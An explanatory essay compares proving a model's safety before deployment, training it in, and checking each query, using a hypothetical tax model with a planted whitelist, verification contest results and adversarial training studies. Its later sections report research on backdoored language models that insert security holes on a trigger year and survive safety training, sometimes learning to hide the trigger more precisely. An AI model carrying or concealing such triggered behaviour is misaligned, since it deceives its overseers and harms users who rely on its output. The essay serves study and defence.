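# Checking an AI model's safety once, before deployment, or on every query

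## The question and the terms it needs

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Banks use such models to screen loan applications, carmakers use them to read road signs, and the public asks them all sorts of questions. Anyone who relies on a model needs a reason to think its answers are safe to act on. Developers can try to provide one by changing the training until the model behaves well. They or an outside auditor can test the finished model before release or prove something about it. Or the people who run the model can accept it as it is and check each answer as it appears. These approaches differ in the resources they require and in how much they can establish, especially for failures too rare for ordinary testing to find.

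### Models, queries and averages

Mathematically, a trained model is a function $f$ that assigns an answer $f(x)$ to each input $x$. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses only this definition because none of its methods depends on how the function works inside. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) treats the answer as a random draw. A query is one input to a deployed model together with the model's answer. A safety property is a statement about the model's behaviour that should be true, such as "the model flags fraudulent tax filings".

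Developers usually report how good a model is as its average accuracy on examples that were not used in training. Amit and colleagues call a model $\alpha$-correct if it has at least probability $\alpha$ of correctly answering an input drawn at random from a distribution $\mu$. The claim is specific to $\mu$, which describes which inputs occur and how often. In their example, a student named Bob asks a language model an algebra question, knowing that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks. If his question were a random draw from the benchmark, the answer would have a 90% chance of being right. But Bob chose the question because he could not solve it, and the model could fail on every question of that type and still score 90%. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (2022) makes the same point about trained models in general, that the guarantee applies to the average over query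 points and not to any one of them.

Two models can have the same average error rate but make their errors on different inputs. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) gives an example from research design, where a model predicts experimental results so that scientists can pick promising candidates without running every experiment. Two models had nearly the same error rate when auditors sampled inputs uniformly, 0.247 and 0.252, but in deployment the failure rate was 0.000 for one and 1.000 for the other. They differed in where their errors lay relative to the candidates that the selection step picked, which uniform sampling does not test.

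### A tax model with a secret list

The 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues opens with an example that illustrates most of the difficulties. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, wants a model to do the first screening of tax filings. The model reads a filing and the person's dossier and predicts whether the filing is fraudulent. A human auditor examines the filings that the model flags, and the IRS approves the rest without further review. The IRS lacks the expertise to build the model, so it buys one from a company called Eve. The model is 90% accurate on filings drawn at random from the US population. However, Eve has also secretly added a whitelist of people whose filings the model always marks as honest, and a blacklist of people whom it sends to audit with high probability.

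The IRS can easily confirm the model's 90% accuracy, but the test will almost certainly not expose the whitelist. Suppose the whitelist holds 1,000 of 100 million filers, and the IRS tests the model on 10,000 random filings. The chance that the test includes anyone on the list is just under 10%. If it does, that person's filing could help reveal the whitelist only if it is fraudulent, since the model should pass an honest filing. Even then, that error would be one of roughly a thousand in the test.

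The whitelist is a hidden local failure, meaning wrong or harmful behaviour on so few inputs that average performance does not reveal it. The trigger is the input, or the feature of an input, that causes the failure, which here is the identity of a listed person. Eve could instead run a tax evasion service by building the model so that every possible filing would pass with some small secret change, perhaps writing "133 E 64th St." in place of "133 East 64th Street". Only Eve has the key for finding the right change for each filing, and she sells the changes to people who want to commit fraud. Unlike the whitelist, which serves a fixed group of people, this second trigger is available to any filer who pays.

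A backdoor is a hidden local failure that someone put into a model on purpose. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, define a backdoored model as one that agrees with a clean model on every input without the trigger and returns a result the attacker chose beforehand on inputs with it. In their example, the attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a yellow square on them to a self-driving car's training data and labels them as speed limit signs. A sticky note on a real stop sign then makes the car drive through the junction. The attacker may need very little access. Li and colleagues report an earlier face recognition experiment in which adding five doctored images to a training set of 600,000 was enough. The motive can also be commercial. *Spoofing Generalization* (2021) describes a hypothetical publisher of a medical model who makes it deliberately wrong for one group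 of patients and then sells them a new drug.

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor more loosely in the 2024 paper, without requiring a trigger mechanism. Many different functions reach any given level of accuracy, and a backdoor is any procedure an attacker uses to select one of them for bad ends. An accuracy test cannot rule out a backdoor under this definition, because every function the attacker might select passes the test.

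Training can also produce hidden local failures by accident. If the IRS had trained its own model on past filings that included hardly any from some unusual kind of small business, the model might pass every fraudulent filing of that kind and still be 90% accurate. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) discusses a bank that buys a loan classifier, and observes that random spot-checks miss wrong behaviour on rare inputs even if the seller is honest. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology report of the US standards institute NIST, also distinguishes attacks from design and implementation flaws that cause failures with no adversary present.

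How to reason about a failure depends on whether it is accidental or planted. An accidental failure does harm about as often as the affected inputs turn up, so its rarity is somewhat reassuring. A backdoor is a planted failure, and its trigger may almost never occur by chance yet appear whenever its owner chooses to use it. Planted failures can also be designed to escape inspection, in some cases provably so under standard cryptographic assumptions, while accidental ones are not designed to evade any particular test.

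### Three times at which one can act

The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues sorts possible defences against backdoors by when they apply: during training, after training but before use, and when an input arrives. The same division works equally well for failures that nobody planted.

During training, the IRS could require Eve to prove that she ran an agreed training procedure on agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues see several weaknesses in this. Some of their own backdoors tamper only with the random numbers used in training, so the proof must also cover the source of randomness. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training alone. The scheme also suits a supplier who only rents out computing power, but the IRS went to Eve because it did not know how to design the training. Such proofs are one option among several. A training-time fix is any change to training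 meant to make the model itself have the property.

After the IRS receives the finished model and before the first real filing arrives, it can run a model-level check, which is a test or a proof about the model made without knowing any particular query. It can also try to disrupt whatever Eve planted by training the model for a few more rounds with gradient descent. This is the standard method of adjusting a model's internal numbers in small steps. The extra training may fail, because Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures to construct backdoors that persist through such updates.

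The last opportunity is a per-query check, which is a test, proof or correction that someone applies to one query when it arrives. The version in the 2022 paper adds random noise to the input before running the model, which may stop a delicate trigger, such as an odd spelling, from working. This is mitigation, because it aims to remove the effect of a possible failure without first deciding whether there is one. It works only if the defender knows a bound on how far the trigger changes the input, and an attacker who knows what noise to expect can prepare a trigger that survives it. The method does nothing against the whitelist, because Eve can make the model pass every filing that resembles a listed person's. The 2024 paper raises this objection to noise-based defences in general.

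Some authors instead distinguish checks made before deployment from those made after. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) does this, and in *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024), Lycklama, Viand and colleagues separate audits of a model in advance from audits that follow a particular prediction, sometimes long afterwards. If a taxpayer on Eve's blacklist asks why the IRS audits her every year, she is asking for the second kind of audit of the model. Such an audit comes too late to stop the first bad answer, but it may expose the blacklist.

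### Three kinds of claim

People who call a model "safe" may be claiming quite different things. Write $\varphi(x, y)$ for the statement that answer $y$ is acceptable for input $x$. Then one can claim that

- one answer is acceptable: $\varphi(x_0, f(x_0))$ holds for the input $x_0$ at hand;
- every answer in a set $S$ of inputs is acceptable: $\varphi(x, f(x))$ holds for all $x$ in $S$;
- answers are acceptable on average: for $x$ drawn from a distribution $D$, $\varphi(x, f(x))$ holds with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$.

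Much of what auditors measure belongs to the last kind. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) show in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* that accuracy, group fairness, harmlessness and average-case robustness reduce to the expected value of a score on random inputs, which an auditor can estimate by sampling.

In the tax model, some of these claims can be true while others are false. If a man on the whitelist files a fraudulent return, the claim of 90% average accuracy is true, but the claims that the model answers correctly about him and that it flags every fraudulent return are both false. If a woman on neither list files a fraudulent return and the model flags it, the claim about her answer is true, but the claim about all fraudulent returns is still false, and so would be a claim of 99% average accuracy. A proof that the model flags every fraudulent return from an unlisted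 person who reports no income would establish the model's answer on each of those returns. It would not raise the overall accuracy above 90%, and it would not apply to the man, whose return is outside that set.

The choice of property matters as much as the choice of inputs. A certificate is a checkable proof or bound showing that a stated property holds for one input or a set. One property that researchers would like to certify is robustness, which requires that no small change to an input changes the answer. The model may be robust on the whitelisted man's return, since it passes the return however he spells his address, but its answer is still wrong. In the case of Eve's evasion service, the model correctly flags a fraudulent return but would approve it after one small edit, so it is not robust on that return. Average accuracy barely changes, because almost nobody makes the right edit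 by chance.

A claim about a set applies to each of its members, and it implies a claim about the average if the set contains everything the distribution can produce. An average below 100% doesn't identify which inputs fail. It can also go out of date even if the model stays the same. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* points out that the data may shift after deployment and that users may change their behaviour in response to the system. Tax evaders who work out what gets through would be an example.

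Checking each answer also requires a claim about the checker. Amit and colleagues study models that must prove each answer to a separate verification program. The program is sound if, for every input and every wrong answer, it accepts with at most a small stated probability, whichever model supplies the proof. Soundness covers all inputs, and a mathematician can establish it once without examining the model. How often the model gets a right answer accepted is still an average over inputs. The approach requires a task where a program can verify answers efficiently, and determining whether a taxpayer has hidden income is not obviously such a task.

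### What to compare, and why most authors combine

The approaches can be compared by cost, coverage and strength of guarantee. Cost must be judged against a baseline. If a human auditor read every filing, Eve's model would pose no danger, but the IRS would have no reason to buy it. The theoretical work sets similar limits. Amit and colleagues require the verifier to do less work than an honest prover, since otherwise the verifier could compute the answer itself. The 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues requires that removing a backdoor take fewer resources than training a new model. Couteau and colleagues count the cost of collecting an input separately from the cost of running the model and judging its output, because the judging may require paid experts.

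Coverage is the share of possible or actual inputs for which a check gives a verdict. The proof about returns with no income may cover a great many possible returns but very few of the ones people file. Strength of guarantee ranges from a proof that holds without exception, to a bound that fails with a small stated probability, to a test result with no bound.

Few authors treat the approaches as rivals. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) says developers are adopting defence in depth, which means layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does limited damage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors, divides the field in much the same way, into risk assessment, safety methods during development and control after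 deployment. It now adds a fourth area, the resilience of society to failures, arguing that prevention has not been enough. Lycklama and colleagues give more specific reasons for combining the approaches. Audits before deployment can look only for known problems, some kinds of audit need the actual prediction, and people often recognise a bad prediction only well after the model has made it.

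## The case for proving a property of the whole model before deployment

Random testing would almost certainly miss the whitelist in Eve's tax model, but a proof can cover every input in a stated set, including those nobody thought of. Suppose the IRS obtains the model's internal numbers and proves that any two filings that differ only in the taxpayer's name and number receive the same verdict. This rules out any whitelist keyed to those two fields, and the IRS doesn't need to know who might be on it or define fraud.

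Proving a property of this kind is called formal verification, and a computer program nearly always does it. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the usual argument for it in cars, aircraft and medical diagnosis, where errors are intolerable: each test checks only one of the admissible inputs. The other attraction is that the IRS pays for the proof only once. Screening the hundred-millionth return costs no more than it would have without a proof, but if Eve updates the model, the IRS has to ask whether the proof still applies.

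### Preconditions, postconditions and counterexamples

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write a safety property of a network $f$ as

$$x \in D_{\text{in}} \implies f(x) \in D_{\text{out}}.$$

The precondition, on the left side, defines the set of inputs, and the postcondition, on the right side, defines the acceptable outputs. The property holds if every input that meets the precondition produces an output that meets the postcondition.

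A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove such a claim. It usually checks whether any input meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition. Such an input is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the model once. If the verifier shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property. Some verifiers can also return "unknown" when their method is too crude to decide.

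### Two neurons worked by hand

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs with certain weights and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. Here is a network with one input and two such neurons:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5).$$

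The precondition is $0 \le x \le 1$ and the postcondition is $y \le 0.6$. Trying a few values of $x$ suggests that the property is true, but there are infinitely many values to try.

Bound propagation starts from the range of the input and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's value. In the simplest version, every range is an interval. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. The quantity $x - 0.5$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ lies between 0 and 0.5. The largest difference these intervals allow is $1 - 0$, so the method establishes only that $y \le 1$. This bound is true but too weak, because the calculation pairs the first neuron's largest value, which occurs only at $x = 1$, with the second neuron's smallest, which occurs only when $x \le 0.5$.

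Case splitting removes the problem. The second neuron changes its behaviour at $x = 0.5$, so the verifier treats the two sides separately and keeps each neuron's value as an expression in $x$:

- If $0 \le x \le 0.5$, the second neuron outputs 0, so $y = x$, which is at most 0.5.
- If $0.5 \le x \le 1$, it outputs $x - 0.5$, so $y = x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$.

The maximum is therefore 0.5, and the property holds. The split alone would not have been enough to prove this, because with plain intervals on the right-hand half, the first neuron still reaches 1 and the second still reaches 0, so the bound stays at 1.

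Practical verifiers put off splitting because it takes a lot of computation. They first enclose each undecided ReLU between two straight lines and propagate these bounds through the network. For any slope $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ is at least $\lambda(x - 0.5)$, which gives $y \le x - \lambda(x - 0.5)$. The right side is largest at $x = 1$, where it equals $1 - \lambda/2$. A slope of 0 gives the useless bound of 1 again, while any slope from 0.8 to 1 proves the property without a split. DeepPoly, a method that Urban explains in *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024), chooses the slope by a fixed rule, which gives 0 for this neuron. The newer α-CROWN, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin build on, adjusts the slopes step by step to tighten the bound. If the bound is still too loose with good slopes, the verifier splits on a neuron, computes new bounds for each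 half and repeats. This procedure, called branch and bound, ends when the verifier has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

A verifier with loose bounds may fail to prove a true property, but anything it does prove still holds. Urban compares loose bounds to rounding up the prices in a shopping basket. If goods worth €14.20 round up to €16, a shopper with €15 puts something back unnecessarily, but a shopper with enough money for the rounded total can always pay. Bounds also get looser as networks get deeper. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced linear bounds with plain intervals in parts of a network to save memory, the final bounds moved by about 4 to 6 units in a four-layer network and by 750 or more in a six-layer one.

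The same small network shows what happens to a planted failure. Suppose Eve adds three more neurons, which contribute

$$5000\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.7) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.7001) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.7002)].$$

This is zero except for a spike between 0.7 and 0.7002, where $y$ rises to 1. A tester who tries 1,000 random values of $x$ has about a 15% chance of hitting one that breaks the property. A verifier that splits at each neuron's switching point has five intervals to examine. On the third, it finds $y = 0.5 + 5000(x - 0.7)$, which reaches 1 at $x = 0.7001$. The verifier does not have to be told where the trigger is, and a narrower spike would be no harder to find.

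### Why the number of cases can explode

With one input, each extra neuron adds only about one interval, but with many inputs the neurons can switch on and off in almost any combination. Then $n$ undecided neurons allow up to $2^n$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 neurons. Verifiers rarely have to check anywhere near that many, because the bounds settle most neurons immediately and close many cases early. Still, no known method avoids exponential time on every network.

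Searching for a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete, a result that Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit to the paper on Reluplex, an early verifier. A problem is NP-complete if its solutions are quick to check and a fast general method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. The Reluplex proof starts from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem that asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ equals 1 when this clause is true and 0 when it is false, so one neuron can represent one clause. A few more neurons can detect any input that is not exactly 0 or 1. The resulting network has an input that satisfies all the clauses exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network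 would be fast on every 3-SAT problem.

A developer cannot tell from the size of a network whether a proof will take two seconds or never finish, and a verifier that runs out of time provides no evidence either way. The developer can instead use a fast method and accept that it will often return "unknown". The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such methods sometimes make "stupid mistakes" because their bounds are so loose, but that they work well in practice.

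### What the tools of 2026 can prove

The best evidence on scale comes from an annual contest in which the organisers run every verifier on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report the latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools took part. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on seven of the 24 groups of problems give an idea of the range:

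| Network | Parameters | Inputs covered by one problem | Proved | Violated | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | a region of aircraft positions and speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | the whole bounded state space | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | a box around paraphrases of one sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
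| Small-image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | slight changes to one image | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic sign classifier | 0.9–1.8 million | slight changes to one image | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photo classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | changes to some or all pixels of one image | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | slight changes to one image | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Verifying the aircraft networks has become much faster. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem. Tools can also solve some worst-case problems. The contest includes 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all.

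The number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. The winner solved every problem on a network with 138 million parameters but failed on more than a third of the problems on transformers with fewer than 80,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformers, because the designers of the transformer problems had removed the images that a simple method could already verify. Manino and colleagues instead measure size in neurons and describe anything beyond a few million as a challenge.

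A verifier is software and can have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers scored as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. The least reliable tool gave 955, and its developer blames a late bug for part of its poor showing. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any other tool. That result is hard to trust because the designers had also removed most of the images with known counterexamples, which left few chances to expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

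### Inside the set and outside it

If the verifier is right, a proof means that no input in the set breaks the postcondition, which rules out any failure of that kind within the set, accidental or planted, however rare. The proof usually concerns the network as a mathematical function, so rounding errors in the running software can still break the postcondition. The proof also doesn't cover inputs outside the set, or other kinds of failure inside it. If the IRS proves that names and taxpayer numbers make no difference, Eve can still identify a client by employer, postcode and date of birth.

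One group of problems in the contest, SoundnessBench, comes close to testing this advantage. It hides counterexamples that are hard to find with the standard search method, which repeatedly nudges an input in whichever direction makes the output worse. A baseline tool that combined this search with simple bounds found none, while the two best tools found 45 and 39. This shows that a verifier can find failures that a common kind of testing misses. However, the networks are synthetic and the α,β-CROWN team designed the benchmark, so we can't infer from this result how the tools would do against an attacker who uses other methods.

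Many proofs, however, cover very small sets of inputs. The most studied property is local robustness, meaning robustness to changes of at most $\varepsilon$ around one chosen input. For images, $\varepsilon$ is often one or two steps of brightness on a scale of 255. One set of contest problems involves a camera moving through a room, and its designers give movements of a hundredth of a millimetre as an example. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, criticises robustness research for relying on narrow and artificial models of attack, while real images change because of rain, fog or people altering the scene.

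The sets are kept small for two reasons. First, a wider set leaves more neurons undecided, so the search takes longer. Second, no useful classifier of continuous inputs can be robust everywhere. If a model accepts some inputs and rejects others, there is a border between them, and two inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close.

This weakens the claim to have verified the whole model. Kaulen, one of the contest's organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six classifiers, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. One classifier labelled 83.5% of the images correctly, and the verifier proved that 66.0% of the images were both correctly labelled and robust to changes of two brightness steps. Each proof is exact but covers only one of those 10,000 images. For a new image, a user can infer from the 66.0% only what to expect on average. Getting a proof about that image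 would mean running the verifier again, which would be a per-query check.

A proof about a whole region already covers any later query inside it. The aircraft properties cover ranges of positions and speeds, and the controller properties cover every state within stated limits. Ladner and colleagues include a note from the designers of the controller problems saying that most of the other benchmarks do not cover every state in this way. The controllers have between two and six inputs, while a tax filing has hundreds and an image has thousands.

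### "Harmful" has no formula

Even a verifier that could handle a model of any size would need a property to verify. A language model takes in a sequence of words or word fragments and outputs probabilities for the next one. Nobody knows how to write "this answer is harmful" as a formula over those inputs and outputs. *Science of Safe AI* says that properties that depend on meaning usually have no analytical form, and lists this with scale among the main limits of formal verification. The participants also agreed that harm depends on context. Water spilled by a robot is a nuisance in a laboratory but can be dangerous in the home of someone who needs assistance. Similarly, information about a drug's dose may help a nurse but endanger another reader, and the question may not reveal who is asking.

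One could train a second model to judge whether outputs are harmful and use its verdict as the postcondition. The verifier would then have to analyse both networks, and a successful proof would establish that the second model never classifies the first model's outputs as harmful. The proof would not rule out harmful outputs that the second model misclassifies.

A better reply from defenders of verification is that many useful properties are narrower than "safe". For the tax model, "flags every fraudulent return" has no formula either, since fraud depends on income that the return leaves out, but "ignores the taxpayer's name" does. Checking it means comparing two runs of the same model. The standard file format for verification problems could not express such comparisons until its second version appeared in 2026, and the contest now includes some. One group of 50 problems tests whether aircraft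 networks respond consistently when an input increases, and the best tools found counterexamples to all 50. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) proposes formal certificates of fairness for language models and gives swapping synonyms as an example of a small change that can alter a model's predictions.

Sometimes physics and engineering supply the formula to prove. Another group of contest problems uses networks that predict how to run an electrical grid, where the power at each node must balance and no line may carry more than its limit. The verifier has to show that, for every load in a given set, the predictions never violate these rules by more than a tolerance. α,β-CROWN proved the property in 62 of the 69 problems and found counterexamples in six.

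Developers can also verify one component and leave the rest of the system to other safeguards, such as run-time checks. The sentence classifier in the table is one such component, and its designers suggest that, once verified, it could screen what reaches a larger language model. One version recognises people asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers generated paraphrases of a sentence, drew the smallest box containing their numbers and checked whether the classifier treats every point in the box correctly. It failed for 662 of 1,080 boxes, although it had been trained specifically to be robust inside them.

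Even with a perfect score, the box would not match the language exactly. A paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside it, and some points inside may correspond to no sentence at all, so some of the 662 failures may be harmless. The proof also covers only the small classifier and assumes that the larger model that produces the numbers is reliable. I think the reply succeeds for properties like the grid's, where the formula captures nearly everything the operator cares about. For language, people care about what the sentences mean, but the formula only describes a set of numbers.

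### How far verification of transformers reaches

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, add two difficulties. They repeatedly multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and they use softmax, a function that turns scores into weights that sum to one. Straight lines approximate both operations poorly. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, report that existing methods are fast but often flag properties that in fact hold. Their method rewrites bounds on the products in terms of ReLUs so that a verifier can use the well-developed techniques for ReLUs. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025), in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, work on a richer way of describing sets that can follow softmax more closely. Extracting exact bounds from these sets takes exponential time, so they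 look for a faster approximation.

These efforts lead to more proofs. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) verified many robustness problems that earlier methods could not, and their method's advantage grew with the depth of the network. But the transformers in the 2026 contest have only two or three layers and classify small images with about 60% accuracy, and their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. Commercial language models have billions of parameters and use each word they produce as input for the next, so a property of a whole paragraph depends on hundreds of passes through the network.

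Some researchers try to prove properties of a model's internal workings. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about a single input, such as which word an attention head (a part that decides how much weight each word gets) ranks first, to sets of nearby inputs. Its methods are meant for models the size of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, which are far smaller than today's language models. In one experiment on BERT-tiny, a certificate for a set built from five paraphrases distinguished two heads that a standard certificate for all small changes could not. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explores an approach based on formal language theory, which relates transformers to simpler machines that mathematicians understand well. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, extracts the part of a transformer that performs one task and uses a solver to check claims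 about it, such as whether a given connection is necessary. The results apply only to a finite list of inputs chosen in advance.

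## The case for training the property in and measuring how rarely it fails

People can often recognise a harmful answer when they read one, even though there is no formula for "harmful". A developer can therefore collect and label such answers and try to train the model to stop giving them.

The main advantage of training a safety property into a model, rather than checking every query, is that the protection is part of the model. An outside checker protects nobody if the operator switches it off to save time, or if someone copies the model and runs the copy without it. The checker also misses some bad answers, which matters less when the model rarely produces them. Suppose a model answers badly once in 100 queries and a checker misses one bad answer in 100. If the errors are independent, a bad answer reaches a user once in 10,000 queries. Training the model until it answers badly once in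 10,000 queries reduces this to once in a million with the same checker. Training can also improve the model's answers to inputs that were not in its training data.

The difficulty is knowing how often the retrained model still fails. How precisely a developer needs to know this depends on how much damage one failure can do.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much. Only average performance matters, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. Developers in this situation don't have to anticipate rare inputs, because they can deploy the model, observe its errors and train on them. If the inputs change, the model may do badly for a while, but it adapts before the total losses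 become large.

Christiano also gives a more formal version. Let $\rho$ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, assuming every later decision is good. Let $k$ be the number of decisions that pass before the developer can train on what has happened. Over $T$ decisions, the goal is to lose at most some constant times $\rho k \sqrt{T}$ compared with a model that behaves as intended. If $T$ quadruples, the permitted total loss only doubles, so the permitted average loss per decision halves. But if one decision can lose as much as the system will ever gain, $\rho$ is so large that the bound permits that loss. Mathematicians can prove such bounds for simple, bowl-shaped training problems. Christiano only expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

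The argument also depends on somebody seeing the errors. Nobody at the IRS reviews unflagged returns, so mistakes about the people on Eve's whitelist never enter the training data, and random audits would rarely find them. The IRS might accept this, because 1,000 fraudulent returns cost little compared with all the tax it collects. But a system can be unsafe even when the stakes of each decision are low. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps if people can't understand what each one does.

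A self-driving car that misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign may kill someone before anyone can retrain it. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) define a high-stakes setting as one with an ordinary measure of average performance and a kind of catastrophic failure that must not happen even once in deployment. They assume that people can recognise a catastrophic output when they examine it. People might be able to examine tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not the hundreds of millions the model produces afterwards, so the developer has to find the failures before deployment.

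### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model $f$ to make its average error on typical inputs small. If $L(f, x)$ measures how badly the model does on input $x$, ordinary training minimises the average of $L(f, x)$ over a distribution $D$. Adversarial training aims instead to minimise the worst case,

$$\max_{x \in S} L(f, x),$$

where $S$ is the set of inputs on which the model has to behave. Nobody can compute this maximum for a large model and a broad set, so in practice developers approximate it with a loop:

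1. Train the model on ordinary examples.
2. Have people or programs search for inputs on which it fails.
3. Label those inputs with the correct answer and add them to the training data.
4. Retrain, then search again for failures of the new model.

The loop ends when the search finds nothing more or the money runs out. If the search covers every kind of input that causes catastrophic failures, training makes the model less likely to fail on all of them, but the model may still fail on a kind that the search never reaches.

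Ziegler and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit Redwood Research, tested this on a deliberately modest task. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, which must not introduce any physical injury to a character. They trained a second model, a classifier with 304 million parameters, to reject sentences that introduced an injury so that the first model could try again. The classifier is a per-query check, and they used adversarial training to improve it. The results are still evidence about the training method, but because they did not train the first model to avoid injuries, the results don't show that a generator can become safe without a filter.

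The classifier started with 166,210 labelled examples from fan fiction. In the first round of attacks, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier scored as safe, adding 1,492 training examples. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier made up most of another 12,514 examples. For the third round, the team built a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Contractors used it to produce 4,904 more examples.

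Contractors using the tool needed 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, they needed 20 minutes for the original and 44 for the final one. The remaining failures also tended to be milder. In one passage that fooled the original classifier, a character remarked that an injured hand was "your only one". The worst of ten sampled passages that fooled the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died. However, when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had. Doubling the time contractors needed also falls far short of the project's original aim, which the team's retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), describes as a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injurious completion.

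On ordinary inputs, the experiment couldn't detect any benefit. The team labelled 100,033 fresh passages, of which 2,447 were injurious. The original and final classifiers each missed two. They missed so few mainly because the team had set a very strict threshold, at which the classifier also rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages. The final classifier let through roughly 74,000 harmless passages and two injurious ones, or about one injurious passage in 37,000. At that rate, if a service published 100 million such passages a day, about 2,700 would be injurious. Because this estimate is based on only two misses, it could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

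### Behaviour that survives safety training

Adversarial training is weakest when a failure has a trigger that the search doesn't find. To test this, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues deliberately trained such a failure into language models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). The models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The researchers then applied the standard safety training of the time, including training on good examples, reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) and adversarial training. The behaviour could survive all of these. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

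Gradient descent changes a model in response to its training examples. If none of them contains the trigger, the model can perform perfectly on all of them while keeping the bad behaviour, and training does not directly discourage it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then stopped misbehaving on the inputs the researchers had found but still misbehaved on the real trigger, so it looked safer than it was.

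The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove such behaviour once it exists, but the researchers put the behaviour there on purpose, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary training produces it. Whether the behaviour survives safety training also depends on the trigger. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Further training on helpful, honest and harmless answers was effective against this behaviour but worked poorly against simpler triggers. Their models were fairly small, so the result may not carry over to larger ones. A developer who finds that safety training removed one backdoor can't infer that it would remove another. Some cryptographic constructions also hide the trigger from any efficient search.

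### What the benchmarks of 2026 measure

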